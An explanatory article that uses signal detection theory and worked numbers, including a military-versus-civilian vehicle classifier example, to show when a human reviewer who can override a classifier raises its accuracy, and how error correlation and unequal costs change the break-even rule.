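# When a Human Who Can Override a Classifier Makes It More Accurate

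## What it means for a reviewer to add accuracy to a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts objects into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or scans into tumour or no tumour. Organisations that use one often have a person, the reviewer, check its output, with the power to change it. They usually do this because they expect the reviewer to catch mistakes. Reviewers do catch some, but they also introduce new ones, so the final answers are more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

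Take a classifier that labels vehicles in aerial images as military or civilian. A reviewer sees each image together with the machine's label, and either lets the label stand or reverses it. Accuracy is the share of vehicles whose final label is right. An override is the reviewer's replacement of the machine's label by another. If the override puts the right label in place of a wrong one, it is a correction; if it puts a wrong label in place of a right one, it is a spoiled decision. With two classes every override is one or the other. (With more classes a reviewer can also swap one wrong label for another, which leaves accuracy where it was.)

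Suppose the machine labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 900 right. The reviewer overrides 50 labels, of which 30 were wrong and 20 were right. That leaves 910 correct labels, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. Overrides raise accuracy exactly when they correct more labels than they spoil. The reviewer's correction rate, h, is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer overrides, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false override rate, f, is the share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer overrides, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%. Although f is much smaller than h, it applies to nine times as many labels, so false overrides cancel two thirds of the gain from corrections.

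Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Calling a bus military counts the same as calling a tank civilian, although the consequences are very different. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) raises this issue for radiology and bail decisions, where a human who is less accurate on average may still be worth including if that human prevents rare but very serious errors. So a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be justified, but only on grounds other than accuracy.

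### The machine alone, or the better of the two

Researchers who study people working with classifiers mostly ask about complementary performance, which means that the human and machine together are more accurate than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made it the standard that a human–machine team should meet. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, require the team's average loss (for labels, its error rate) to be strictly lower than both the human's and the machine's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it relative to a task and a dataset, so a pair might have complementary performance on clear daytime images but not on images taken through smoke.

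A reviewer adds accuracy to a classifier when the two together are more accurate than the classifier alone. This is the relevant test for a commander who already has a working classifier and must choose whether to run it with a reviewer. If the classifier scores 90% alone and 91% with the reviewer, the reviewer has added one percentage point, whether they would have scored 85% or 95% unaided. At 95%, it would make sense to switch the classifier off and rely on the reviewer, but whether to use the classifier at all is a separate decision. Complementary performance instead requires the pair to beat whichever of the two is more accurate alone. When that is the classifier, the two tests are the same.

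Vaccaro and colleagues cite two results from a single experimental design that show how much the outcome can vary. On fake hotel reviews, the machine alone reached 73% accuracy, people alone 55%, and people with the machine's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but letting them make the final decision was still four points less accurate than using the machine alone. On photographs of birds, the machine again reached 73%, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%, which was better than either alone. A combined score of 78% would have beaten the machine but not the people, so the combination would not have been complementary.

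A third comparison, between the pair and the human alone, is common in the literature but doesn't help decide whether to add a reviewer. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which people did better with the help of a machine that explained its recommendations. In one, people's accuracy at spotting deceptive reviews rose from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the machine alone scored 87.0%. In all eight studies, the machine would have done better without the people.

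Pooled results show the same pattern. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments and expressed differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation. Combinations of human and machine beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. In the follow-up on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, with the second figure drawn from the 171 comparisons that also measured the machine alone. The follow-up includes open-ended creative tasks, which are quite unlike labelling vehicles. The older review has the result most relevant to a reviewer: where the machine alone outperformed the human alone, the combination fell short of the machine by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems in that review,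 a human made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, which is close to the reviewer's position. However, results varied widely between experiments, so the average is not enough to predict what a particular reviewer will do with a particular machine.

### Where a gain could come from

Suppose the reviewer labels the same 1,000 vehicles without seeing the machine's answers and gets 850 right. Each vehicle then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the machine was right and whether the reviewer was right.

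| | Reviewer alone right | Reviewer alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A chooser who always picked the right answer when the two differed would be wrong only on the 30 vehicles where both answers are wrong, so accuracy would reach 97%. In general, a perfect chooser's accuracy is 1 minus the share of cases where both answers are wrong.

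Perfect choice between the human's and the machine's answers can be far more accurate than either party alone. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 cases, of which the machine gets 12 right and the human 10. By subtraction, both are right on 2, only the machine on 10, only the human on 8, and neither on 5, so perfect choice would get 20 right. Their hypothetical team gets 16. It uses the human's better answer in only 3 of the 8 cases, gets 2 wrong that the machine had right, and solves 3 that neither party could solve alone.

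Those last 3 show the limit of the formula, which bounds what can be gained by choosing between two given answers, but not by discussion or second thoughts. With two-class labels, discussion and second thoughts can add less than it may seem. If the machine and the reviewer are both wrong about a vehicle, they have given it the same wrong label, so the reviewer would have to reject a first impression that the machine has just confirmed.

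Real reviewers fall short of the ceiling because they can see whether they agree with the machine but not who is right. The two agree on 810 vehicles, and the reviewer cannot tell which 30 of those they both got wrong. They disagree on 190, of which the machine is right on 120 and the reviewer on 70. A reviewer who always keeps their first judgment gets 850 vehicles right, one who always defers to the machine gets 900, and one who tosses a coin at each disagreement gets 875 on average, the midpoint. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive the same midpoint for agreement with random tie-breaking. A midpoint can never exceed the higher of two numbers, so a gain requires some further clue about who is right in each case. To beat the machine here, the reviewer must choose correctly in more than 120 of the 190 disagreements, or 63%. The reviewer who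 corrected 30 decisions and spoiled 20 chose correctly in 130, assuming that all the overrides fell among the disagreements.

How much accuracy a reviewer can add depends on the cell of 70 vehicles that only the reviewer gets right. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports that teams outperformed both of their members by only about 3–4%, and attributes this to there being few cases that only one member could handle. Bansal and colleagues point out that when the machine is much more accurate than the person, the person may get wrong every case that the machine does. The cell would then be empty, and no override could help.

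A reviewer can be right on cases that a classifier gets wrong. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and five image classifiers sort deliberately distorted photographs into 16 categories. On some photographs, all six human judges were confident and right, while at most one classifier was right. On others, at least four classifiers were right, while at most one of the six people was.

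### Sensitivity and criterion

The table shows how often each party is right, but not why. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the limits of the senses, provides a model that can explain this. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) includes a short primer on the theory.

Suppose that everything the reviewer notices about a vehicle (tracks, a turret, the paint, what is parked next to it) is combined into one score for how strongly the evidence suggests it is military. Military vehicles tend to score higher than civilian ones, but an army truck under a tarpaulin may score low and a tracked excavator may score high. A plot of how often each score occurs in each class shows two overlapping bell curves, with civilian vehicles on the left and military vehicles on the right. Because the curves overlap, no rule based on this score can sort every vehicle correctly.

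Sensitivity, or d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence is worthless; as d′ grows, they overlap less. The reviewer also needs a criterion, which is the amount of evidence required before answering "military". Raising it makes the reviewer call fewer civilian vehicles military but miss more military ones. Sensitivity depends on the image and the eye, but an observer can move the criterion at will. For instance, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can move it in response to the payoffs for different outcomes. A classifier has the same two parts when it computes a score and compares it with a threshold.

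Sensitivity converts into accuracy in a few steps. Following the convention in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, put the midpoint between the curves at 0 and let each have a standard deviation of 1. The military curve then has its centre at +d′/2 and the civilian curve at −d′/2. Place the criterion at 0, the neutral position. The reviewer labels a military vehicle correctly whenever its evidence lands above 0, that is, unless noise drags it down by more than d′/2 standard deviations. The probability of this is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. By symmetry the figure for civilian vehicles is the same. So if the two classes are equally common,

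accuracy = Φ(d′/2).

The best achievable accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, for d′ = 2, compared with 69.1% for d′ = 1 and 93.3% for d′ = 3. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) gives the inverse relation, in which d′ is twice the standard-normal value that corresponds to the best achievable accuracy. If half of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the machine, with 90% accuracy, has a d′ of about 2.56, and the reviewer, with 85% accuracy, has a d′ of about 2.07.

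Both conditions on the formula matter. If d′ stays at 2 but the criterion moves up from 0 to 1, the reviewer recognises 97.7% of civilian vehicles but only half of the military ones, and accuracy drops to 73.9% although the evidence is as good as before. If the criterion stays at 0 but only one vehicle in ten is military, accuracy remains 84.1%, which is worse than the 90% from calling every vehicle civilian. The best criterion for that mix is about 1.1 standard deviations above the midpoint and gives 93.0% accuracy. The formula also assumes that the curves have equal widths, which Das and Geisler describe as limiting and do not assume in their own methods.

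The theory also applies to reviewing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task in which the signal is faulty behaviour. For the vehicle reviewer, the signal is a wrong label, so a correction is a hit and a spoiled decision is a false alarm. Psychologists compute d′, the measure of sensitivity, from the rates of each, which here are h and f. With h at 30% and f at 2.2%, the reviewer's sensitivity to wrong labels is about 1.5. On the same pair of curves, a second reviewer with the same sensitivity but a criterion loose enough to catch half of the machine's errors would have a false override rate of about 6.9%. That means 50 corrections and about 62 spoiled decisions. Accuracy would fall to 88.8%, which is lower than the machine's accuracy without review, even though the second reviewer catches more errors than the first.

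### Three ways to be useful

A decider who can sense how far the evidence lies from the criterion has grounds to be more confident when it is farther away. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, of the labels that a calibrated reviewer gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration differs from confidence discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a decider's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

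A reviewer can improve on the machine alone only by correcting enough of the 70 vehicles without wrongly overriding the machine on too many of the 120. The first condition is that the machine makes errors the reviewer does not share. The second is that confidence is informative, so that the reviewer tends to override when right and give way when wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that both conditions matter when a statistical model combines the answers, though they compared human-machine pairs with pairs of humans and pairs of machines, which is a harder test than beating one machine alone. The third condition is that the reviewer has private information, meaning evidence about the case that the machine's output does not already contain. An example is a radio message that a relief convoy is due on the road at noon, which even a skilled reviewer could not learn from the image.

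## The break-even rule for an override

All three conditions affect accuracy through the correction rate h and the false override rate f. These two rates and the machine's accuracy determine whether the reviewer helps.

Call the machine's accuracy a. Of N labels, aN are right and (1 − a)N are wrong. The reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong labels. With two classes each of those overrides is a correction, so the reviewer gains (1 − a)hN right labels. The reviewer also overrides a share f of the right labels and so loses afN of them. As a share of all N cases,

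change in accuracy = (1 − a)h − af.

The change is positive when (1 − a)h is larger than af, which is the same as saying that

h/f > a/(1 − a).

A reviewer who overrides a share h of the machine's errors and a share f of its right answers raises accuracy when h/f exceeds the ratio of the machine's right answers to its errors. Suppose the machine is right on 900 of 1,000 vehicles, h is 60% and f is 5%. The reviewer then corrects 60 errors and spoils 45 right answers, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. The required ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, and the reviewer's ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12. The gain would vanish if f rose by only 1.7 percentage points, to 6.7%, whereas h would have to fall by 15 points, to 45%, to have the same effect.

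The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Before the review, the odds that a label is right are a/(1 − a), here 9 to 1. An override is evidence that the label is wrong, and h/f measures the strength of that evidence. This reviewer is 12 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one, so the odds that an overridden label was wrong are 12 to 9. That is a probability of 57%, which matches the 60 corrections among 105 overrides. With two classes, the rule therefore requires that more than half of all overrides be corrections. If the machine were right 99% of the time, the reviewer would need a ratio h/f of 99 to break even.

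### Why neither rate is enough alone

A reviewer who reversed every label would catch all of the machine's errors but bring accuracy down to 10%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) includes a model of error checking that rules this out by fixing the false alarm rate in advance. The checker sees a noisy measurement that tends to be higher when an error is present, and rejects the output if the measurement passes a cut-off. A more precise measurement lets fewer errors through at the same false alarm rate. By the same reasoning, a vehicle reviewer who holds the false alarm rate f at 5% needs a hit rate h above 45% to break even with a 90% accurate machine, which requires a sensitivity to wrong labels (d′) of about 1.5.

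The number of overrides is also a poor guide to final accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a machine with 66.7% accuracy whose users follow 66.7% of its recommendations. The users reach 100% accuracy if they reject all the wrong recommendations, but only 33.3% if every recommendation they reject was right. The vehicle reviewer's 105 overrides could likewise have produced any accuracy from 79.5% to 99.5%, depending on which of the classifier's answers they replaced.

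This is a good reason to measure people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends. But published rates can't always be used directly in the rule, because researchers divide by different totals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and under-reliance, the share of right recommendations that they don't switch to. These resemble 1 − h and f, but they include only cases where the person's first answer differed from the machine's.

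The reviewer in the previous section corrected 30 labels and spoiled 20, all in the 190 disagreements. Over all 1,000 vehicles, h is 30% and f is 2.2%, a ratio of 13.5, which is above the required 9. Within the disagreements, the reviewer overrode 30 of 70 wrong labels (43%) and 20 of 120 right ones (17%), a ratio of about 2.6. The machine is right on only 120 of those 190 cases, so the ratio to beat there is 120/70, or 1.7. Comparing 2.6 with 9 would wrongly suggest that the reviewer does harm. Either calculation shows that the reviewer helps, as long as h, f and a all refer to the same set of cases.

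The rule can also put an upper limit on h/f when a study reports only overall accuracy. In a lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. If they overrode all of the model's errors, they must also have overridden about 27% of its right answers. That puts h/f below 4, and they needed 9 to break even. If they overrode fewer errors, the ratio was even lower.

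### More than two classes

With two classes, a reviewer who knows that a label is wrong also knows the right one, but this isn't always true with more classes. For example, if a classifier sorts vehicles into tanks, self-propelled guns, army trucks, buses, tractors and excavators, it may label a self-propelled gun a tank. A reviewer may see that this is wrong but change the label to "excavator", which does not improve accuracy.

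Let g be the share of overridden errors for which the reviewer picks the right new label. The gain shrinks to (1 − a)hg while the loss stays at af, so the rule becomes

h/f > a/((1 − a)g).

The reviewer with h = 60% and f = 5% has a ratio of 12. If g is 75%, the required ratio is also 12, so the reviewer's 45 corrections only offset the 45 correct decisions they spoil. A reviewer who could recognise errors but had to guess among the five remaining types would have a g of 20% and need a ratio of 45 to break even.

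For accuracy to rise, corrections must still outnumber spoiled decisions, but they need not be more than half of all overrides, since some overrides are now neutral. With g at 80%, the same reviewer makes 48 corrections, 45 spoiled decisions and 12 neutral changes. Accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points even though only 46% of the overrides are corrections.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, apply this accounting to AI models that answer competition mathematics questions, which have many possible wrong answers. They take a model's most frequent answer over 16 attempts and let a second procedure replace it. The change in accuracy is the share of cases overridden, multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that are corrections and the share that are spoiled decisions. The formula separates how often the second procedure intervenes from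 how good its interventions are. No human took part, but the same formula applies to human overrides.

### Passing the rule while overriding too often

The ratio h/f is an average over all of a reviewer's overrides. Some overrides rest on strong evidence, such as a clearly visible bus window on an object the classifier labeled a tank, and others on a vague impression. A reviewer can meet the break-even rule on average even if their weakest overrides lower accuracy.

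The signal detection model of the previous section assumes that the reviewer's evidence that a label is wrong follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right labels and one for wrong ones. Under that model, h = 60% and f = 5% imply a d′ of about 1.9, and evidence just strong enough to trigger an override is only 3.75 times as common with wrong labels as with right ones. When right labels outnumber wrong ones 9 to 1, only about 29% of such borderline overrides would be corrections.

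The reviewer should therefore demand stronger evidence, up to the point where a borderline override is as likely to correct a label as to spoil one. At that point, the evidence is 9 times as common with wrong labels as with correct ones. With that criterion, h falls to about 42% and f to about 1.8%, giving 42 corrections and 16 spoiled decisions. Accuracy rises from 91.5% to 92.6%, although the reviewer misses 18 errors they used to catch. In this model, even a reviewer with a d′ of 1 can improve accuracy by overriding only on very strong evidence, but by little more than one vehicle in 1,000 at best.

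Ma and Zhang found the same trade-off in their experiments. They asked for eight additional answers and replaced the original only if a minimum number agreed on an alternative. When the additional answers came from programs that the model wrote and the experimenters ran, a minimum of five gave 2.81 corrections and 0.67 spoiled decisions per 100 cases. A minimum of six gave 2.59 corrections and no spoiled decisions, so accuracy rose by more although fewer errors were corrected. Beyond six, there were no spoiled decisions left to prevent, so a stricter minimum only reduced the number of corrections.

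Their results for second opinions from a less accurate model are closer to the case of a reviewer who is weaker than the machine. When at least five or six matching answers were required, the weaker model spoiled more answers than it corrected, but at seven or eight it corrected more than it spoiled. This pattern is expected if a weak reviewer can help only by intervening rarely. However, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy included zero at every setting, and at the strictest setting the overrides came from only two distinct questions.

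### Unequal costs and a reviewer who may only veto

So far, correcting a wrong decision and spoiling a right one have counted equally. Suppose instead that a "military" label leads to an attack unless the reviewer vetoes it, and that the reviewer never sees the vehicles the machine labels civilian. A veto then prevents an attack on civilians if the label is wrong, but lets a valid target go if it is right.

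Because the reviewer sees only "military" labels, the rule now uses the machine's precision p, the share of those labels that are right, instead of its overall accuracy. Alarm researchers, including Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the positive predictive value. Precision can be far lower than accuracy. If a machine is right on 90% of vehicles of each class but only 100 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it correctly flags 90 military vehicles and wrongly flags 90 civilian ones, so its accuracy is 90% and its precision is 50%. Precision can be even lower for real alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

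Let the loss of a valid attack cost 1 and a wrongful attack cost c, and let h and f now refer to "military" labels only. Per label, vetoes save c(1 − p)h and lose pf. Vetoing therefore pays only if

h/f > p/((1 − p)c).

The required ratio of the veto rate on wrong labels to the veto rate on right ones is p/(1 − p), divided by how many times worse a wrongful attack is than a lost valid one. Here p is the share of "military" labels that are right. If p is 0.90 and a wrongful attack is 5 times as bad as a lost valid one, the required ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. A cautious reviewer who vetoes 60% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones has a ratio of 3. Out of 1,000 "military" labels, this reviewer prevents 60 wrongful attacks and gives up 180 valid ones. The share of right decisions drops from 90% to 78%, but the vetoes are still worth making because they prevent 300 units of harm and cause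 180, counting each lost valid attack as one unit.

O'Brien and Feldman's *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* gives the textbook formula for the best criterion, which leads to the same result. The formula multiplies the odds that there is no signal by a ratio of payoffs. The top of the ratio is the gain from staying silent rather than raising a false alarm when there is no signal, and the bottom is the gain from detecting a signal rather than missing it. For the veto, the signal is a wrong "military" label, so the odds are 9, the payoff ratio is 1/5, and the product is again 1.8. Strictly, 1.8 is the minimum strength of evidence for any single veto to be worthwhile, while the break-even rule applies that number to vetoes on average.

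When the reviewer may change a "civilian" label to "military", the greater harm of a wrongful attack raises the required ratio instead of lowering it. A wrong override then causes a wrongful attack, so the ratio is multiplied by c. If 90% of "civilian" labels are right and c is 5, the reviewer needs a ratio of 45. A reviewer with a ratio of 12 should therefore be allowed to stop attacks but not to start them, even though the machine's two labels are equally reliable.

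A low required ratio can also mean that the machine's label alone does not justify attacking. This is the case when c is greater than p/(1 − p), which puts the required ratio below 1. Even a reviewer who vetoed attacks at random would then pass, because random vetoes have an h equal to f. With a precision of 0.90 and a c of 20, attacks on 1,000 vehicles labeled "military" would hit 900 valid targets, a gain of 900, and 100 civilian vehicles, a loss of 2,000, so it would be better not to attack at all.

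In that situation the reviewer must beat a policy of no attacks, which is much harder than beating the machine. A reviewer with h = 60% and f = 5% lets through 855 valid attacks and 40 wrongful ones, for a net value of 55. If h were 50%, the 50 wrongful attacks would subtract 1,000 and make the result worse than never attacking, even though the reviewer's ratio of h to f would be 10, more than 20 times the 0.45 required to beat the machine. Signal detection theory cannot supply the value of c, which is a moral and legal judgment about civilian lives.

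### Where the idea comes from

The study of how people check machine decisions began with alarms in cockpits, factories and power plants. Wickens and Colcombe trace it to experiments by Pollack and Madans in 1964 and to a detailed analysis by Sorkin and Woods, *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). In that analysis, an automated monitor raises an alarm, and a human operator examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Sorkin and Woods treat the monitor and the operator as two noisy channels with partly correlated noise, and derive how well the combination detects faults.

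Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods show, as their main result, that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together. The break-even rule takes h and f as given, whereas their model starts from the threshold and the operator's strategy, which together determine how many errors the pair makes.

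The vehicle example shows why the two settings can differ. In this version, half the vehicles are military and all errors count equally. The reviewer is 85% accurate alone, uses evidence independent of the machine's within each class, and can only veto "military" labels. At the threshold where the machine alone is most accurate, it scores 90%, and the best possible vetoes raise the pair's accuracy to 91.6%. At a lower threshold, the machine flags 95% of military vehicles instead of 90%, and 18% of civilian ones instead of 10%. Its own accuracy drops to 88.5%, but the pair's rises to 92.3%. The reviewer can remove a false "military" label, but nobody reviews the military vehicles that the machine misses, so the machine should miss fewer of them and leave more false labels for the reviewer to remove.

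This assumes that the reviewer examines each flagged vehicle as carefully as before, which is doubtful when many more are flagged. Sorkin and Woods recommend setting the alarm based on the operator's workload. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the 1985 analysis showed that the human and alarm together may outperform the human alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. People who hear many false alarms also begin to ignore alarms, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect.

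Wickens and Colcombe nevertheless found some support for a lower threshold. Student pilots watched a traffic display for possible collisions while performing a tracking task. In one experiment the alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 aircraft, and in the next it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second alarm, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Both alarms made 20 errors, so no one could have predicted from accuracy alone which would work better with a human.

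Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend signal detection from alarms to the human oversight that laws and ethical guidelines now demand for high-risk AI. They argue that oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, and they separate a person's sensitivity to errors from response bias, the tendency to report an error on given evidence. Response bias corresponds to the criterion in the vehicle example. The errors they consider include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and someone must choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms for unfairness.

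Langer and colleagues derive a framework for asking which features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and which affect bias. The distinction matters when trying to improve a reviewer who falls short of break-even. A reviewer who overrides too readily may only need to require stronger evidence before each override. But if the reviewer can barely tell right labels from wrong ones, a stricter criterion will prevent harm but add almost nothing, and the reviewer needs better evidence. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may have this second problem. Making them form their own assessment did not improve their oversight of a diagnostic system. The proposed remedies include indicators of the system's uncertainty and monitoring by hospitals and developers, who can look for malfunctions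 across many patients.

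## How shared errors limit what a reviewer can correct

In the veto example, the reviewer's evidence was independent of the machine's. That is unlikely when both work from the same image, because darkness, smoke or a bad camera angle makes a vehicle harder for both to identify. They then tend to misidentify the same vehicles, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the machine will not correct it.

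Suppose the machine mislabels 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and the reviewer, working without help, mislabels 200. If their errors are independent, the reviewer mislabels 20% of the vehicles the machine got wrong, the same rate as for the rest. Both are therefore wrong on 20 vehicles, and the reviewer has the right answer for the other 80 that the machine got wrong.

The error correlation, r, measures how far the real overlap departs from this. To compute it, write a 1 for each vehicle that a decider gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right, and take the ordinary correlation between the reviewer's column and the machine's. If e_H is the human's error rate and e_M the machine's,

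share of cases where both are wrong = e_H e_M + r√(e_H(1 − e_H) e_M(1 − e_M)).

In this example, e_H e_M is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12, so an error correlation of 0.3 raises the overlap from 2% of cases to 5.6%. The highest possible correlation is 0.67, where the reviewer shares all of the machine's errors.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only machine wrong | Only reviewer wrong | Disagreements the reviewer must settle correctly to match the machine |
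|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 56 | 44 | 144 | 77% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The reviewer alone is 80% accurate in every row, but the share of the machine's errors that they could correct falls from 80% to 44% to none. Overlap also makes the remaining corrections harder to find. Each additional shared error leaves one fewer vehicle that only the machine got wrong and one fewer that only the reviewer got wrong. Since the machine had fewer of these unshared errors to begin with, it is right in a growing share of the disagreements, and the reviewer has to be more selective about overriding it.

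In the first section's table of 1,000 vehicles, where the reviewer was 85% accurate and both parties were wrong on 30 vehicles, the error correlation was about 0.14. The correlation can also be negative, but only slightly when both deciders are fairly accurate. With error rates of 10% and 20%, it can fall no lower than −0.17, which happens when the two are never wrong together.

The machine's and the reviewer's errors can be positively correlated without a common blind spot, because some images are harder for both. Suppose half the images are clear and half are smoky. The machine is wrong on 2% of the clear images and 18% of the smoky ones, and the reviewer is wrong on 4% and 36%, which keeps their overall error rates at 10% and 20%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 3.3% of all images, which gives an error correlation of 0.11. The reviewer would know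 the right answer for about 67 of the machine's 100 errors instead of 80, because 90 of those errors are on smoky images, where the reviewer is wrong 36% of the time.

### Combining two correlated pieces of evidence

Counting errors shows how many corrections are possible, but the reviewer also needs to know how strong the evidence is to judge when to make them. In the signal detection model, let the machine and the reviewer have scores x_M and x_H for a vehicle, and sensitivities d_M and d_H. Each score has a standard deviation of 1 within a class.

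The evidence correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two scores among vehicles of the same class. Across all vehicles, two competent deciders' scores would be correlated even without shared noise, because both deciders score military vehicles higher. Within a class, any correlation comes from shared noise. For example, low sun on a bus might make it look like an armoured vehicle to both the machine and the reviewer.

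To find the best use of both scores, take the reviewer's score and subtract the part that the machine's score already predicts. This leaves x_H − ρx_M, which within a class has no correlation with the machine's score. The averages of this remainder in the two classes are d_H − ρd_M apart, and its variance is 1 − ρ². The remainder therefore has a sensitivity of (d_H − ρd_M)/√(1 − ρ²). When pieces of evidence are independent, their squared sensitivities add up, so the best combination has

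d′² = d_M² + (d_H − ρd_M)²/(1 − ρ²).

Multiplying out gives the more familiar form,

d′² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρd_Hd_M)/(1 − ρ²).

Steyvers and colleagues derive the same expression, up to scaling, for a human–machine pair in a model that allows more than two classes.

In this example, the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and is 84.1% accurate alone, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 1.5 and is 77.3% accurate alone, and military and civilian vehicles are equally common. The table shows the accuracy of the ideal combination of both scores, and the accuracy the reviewer could reach by seeing only the machine's label and overriding it when their own contrary evidence is strong enough.

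| Evidence correlation ρ | Ideal combination of both scores | Best overrides by a reviewer who sees only the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| 0.75 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.9 | 85.5% | 84.1% |

A reviewer can still improve accuracy when their errors are correlated with the machine's, but by less than when the errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.4, the gain from the ideal combination drops from 5.3 percentage points to 1.7. A reviewer who sees only the label adds about 0.7 points, because they can't tell the machine's borderline labels from its clear ones. A negative correlation helps more than independence does, and at −0.4 the ideal combination is 94.6% accurate.

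The less sensitive human adds nothing exactly when ρ = d_H/d_M, which here is 1.5/2, or 0.75. At that point d_H − ρd_M is 0, so the reviewer's score gives no further information about the vehicle's class once the machine's score is known. Yet the reviewer, working alone, would be right on about 30% of the machine's errors. Those vehicles are correctable in the sense of the first table, but nothing in the reviewer's evidence separates them from the more numerous vehicles on which the reviewer disagrees with the machine and is wrong. However strongly the reviewer's evidence contradicts the machine's label, the label is still more likely to be right than wrong.

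Above a correlation of 0.75, the ideal combination improves again, but in a way that doesn't help a reviewer. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 0.65 on the machine's score and −0.30 on the reviewer's. The two scores contain mostly the same noise, and the reviewer's contains less information about the vehicle, so it is mainly useful for estimating that noise. If the machine's score is barely military and the reviewer's is strongly military, something like low sun has probably pushed both scores up, and the vehicle is probably civilian. A computer with access to both scores could make that correction. A reviewer would have to reverse a "military" label because the vehicle looked very military to them, whereas reviewers normally override a label because they disagree with it.

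When the two deciders are equally sensitive, the ratio d_H/d_M is 1 and the formula simplifies to d′² = 2d²/(1 + ρ). This is larger than d² at every correlation below 1, so combining their scores helps, even if only slightly. If each has a sensitivity of 2 and the correlation is 0.8, the combined scores give 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for either decider alone.

People can apply this kind of weighting in at least one simple task. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, observers watched pairs of stars with correlated horizontal positions and decided whether their source was on the left or the right of the screen. They adjusted for the correlation much as an ideal observer would, although they slightly misjudged its size. A vehicle reviewer has a harder problem because a label doesn't show how strong the machine's evidence was. Seeing the label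 first may also pull the reviewer's judgment towards it.

### How much people and machines overlap

Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with distorted photographs is the best-known attempt to measure evidence correlations between people and image classifiers. They made 4,800 images from 1,200 photographs, using four levels of noise. Each of 145 participants classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The five classifiers were neural networks such as AlexNet and VGG-19. The researchers retrained each one on noisy images to different degrees so that some were more accurate than people and others less.

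In their statistical model, the evidence correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Because of the lower correlation, combining a network with a person could be more accurate than combining it with a second network, even when both networks outperformed people.

Across 320 comparisons, human–machine pairs came out ahead only within a fairly narrow range where the person and the network were about equally accurate. Setting the correlation between human and machine to 0 in the model widened this range but did not remove its limits.

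These limits apply to beating both pairs of humans and pairs of machines. A reviewer can improve on one existing classifier without being nearly as good as it is. The narrow band is based on correlations of 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. With these values in the combination formula, a person improves a network more than a second network as good as the first would only if the person's sensitivity is at least 72% of the first network's. If the person only has to improve on the single network, with positive weight on their evidence, anything above 33% is enough.

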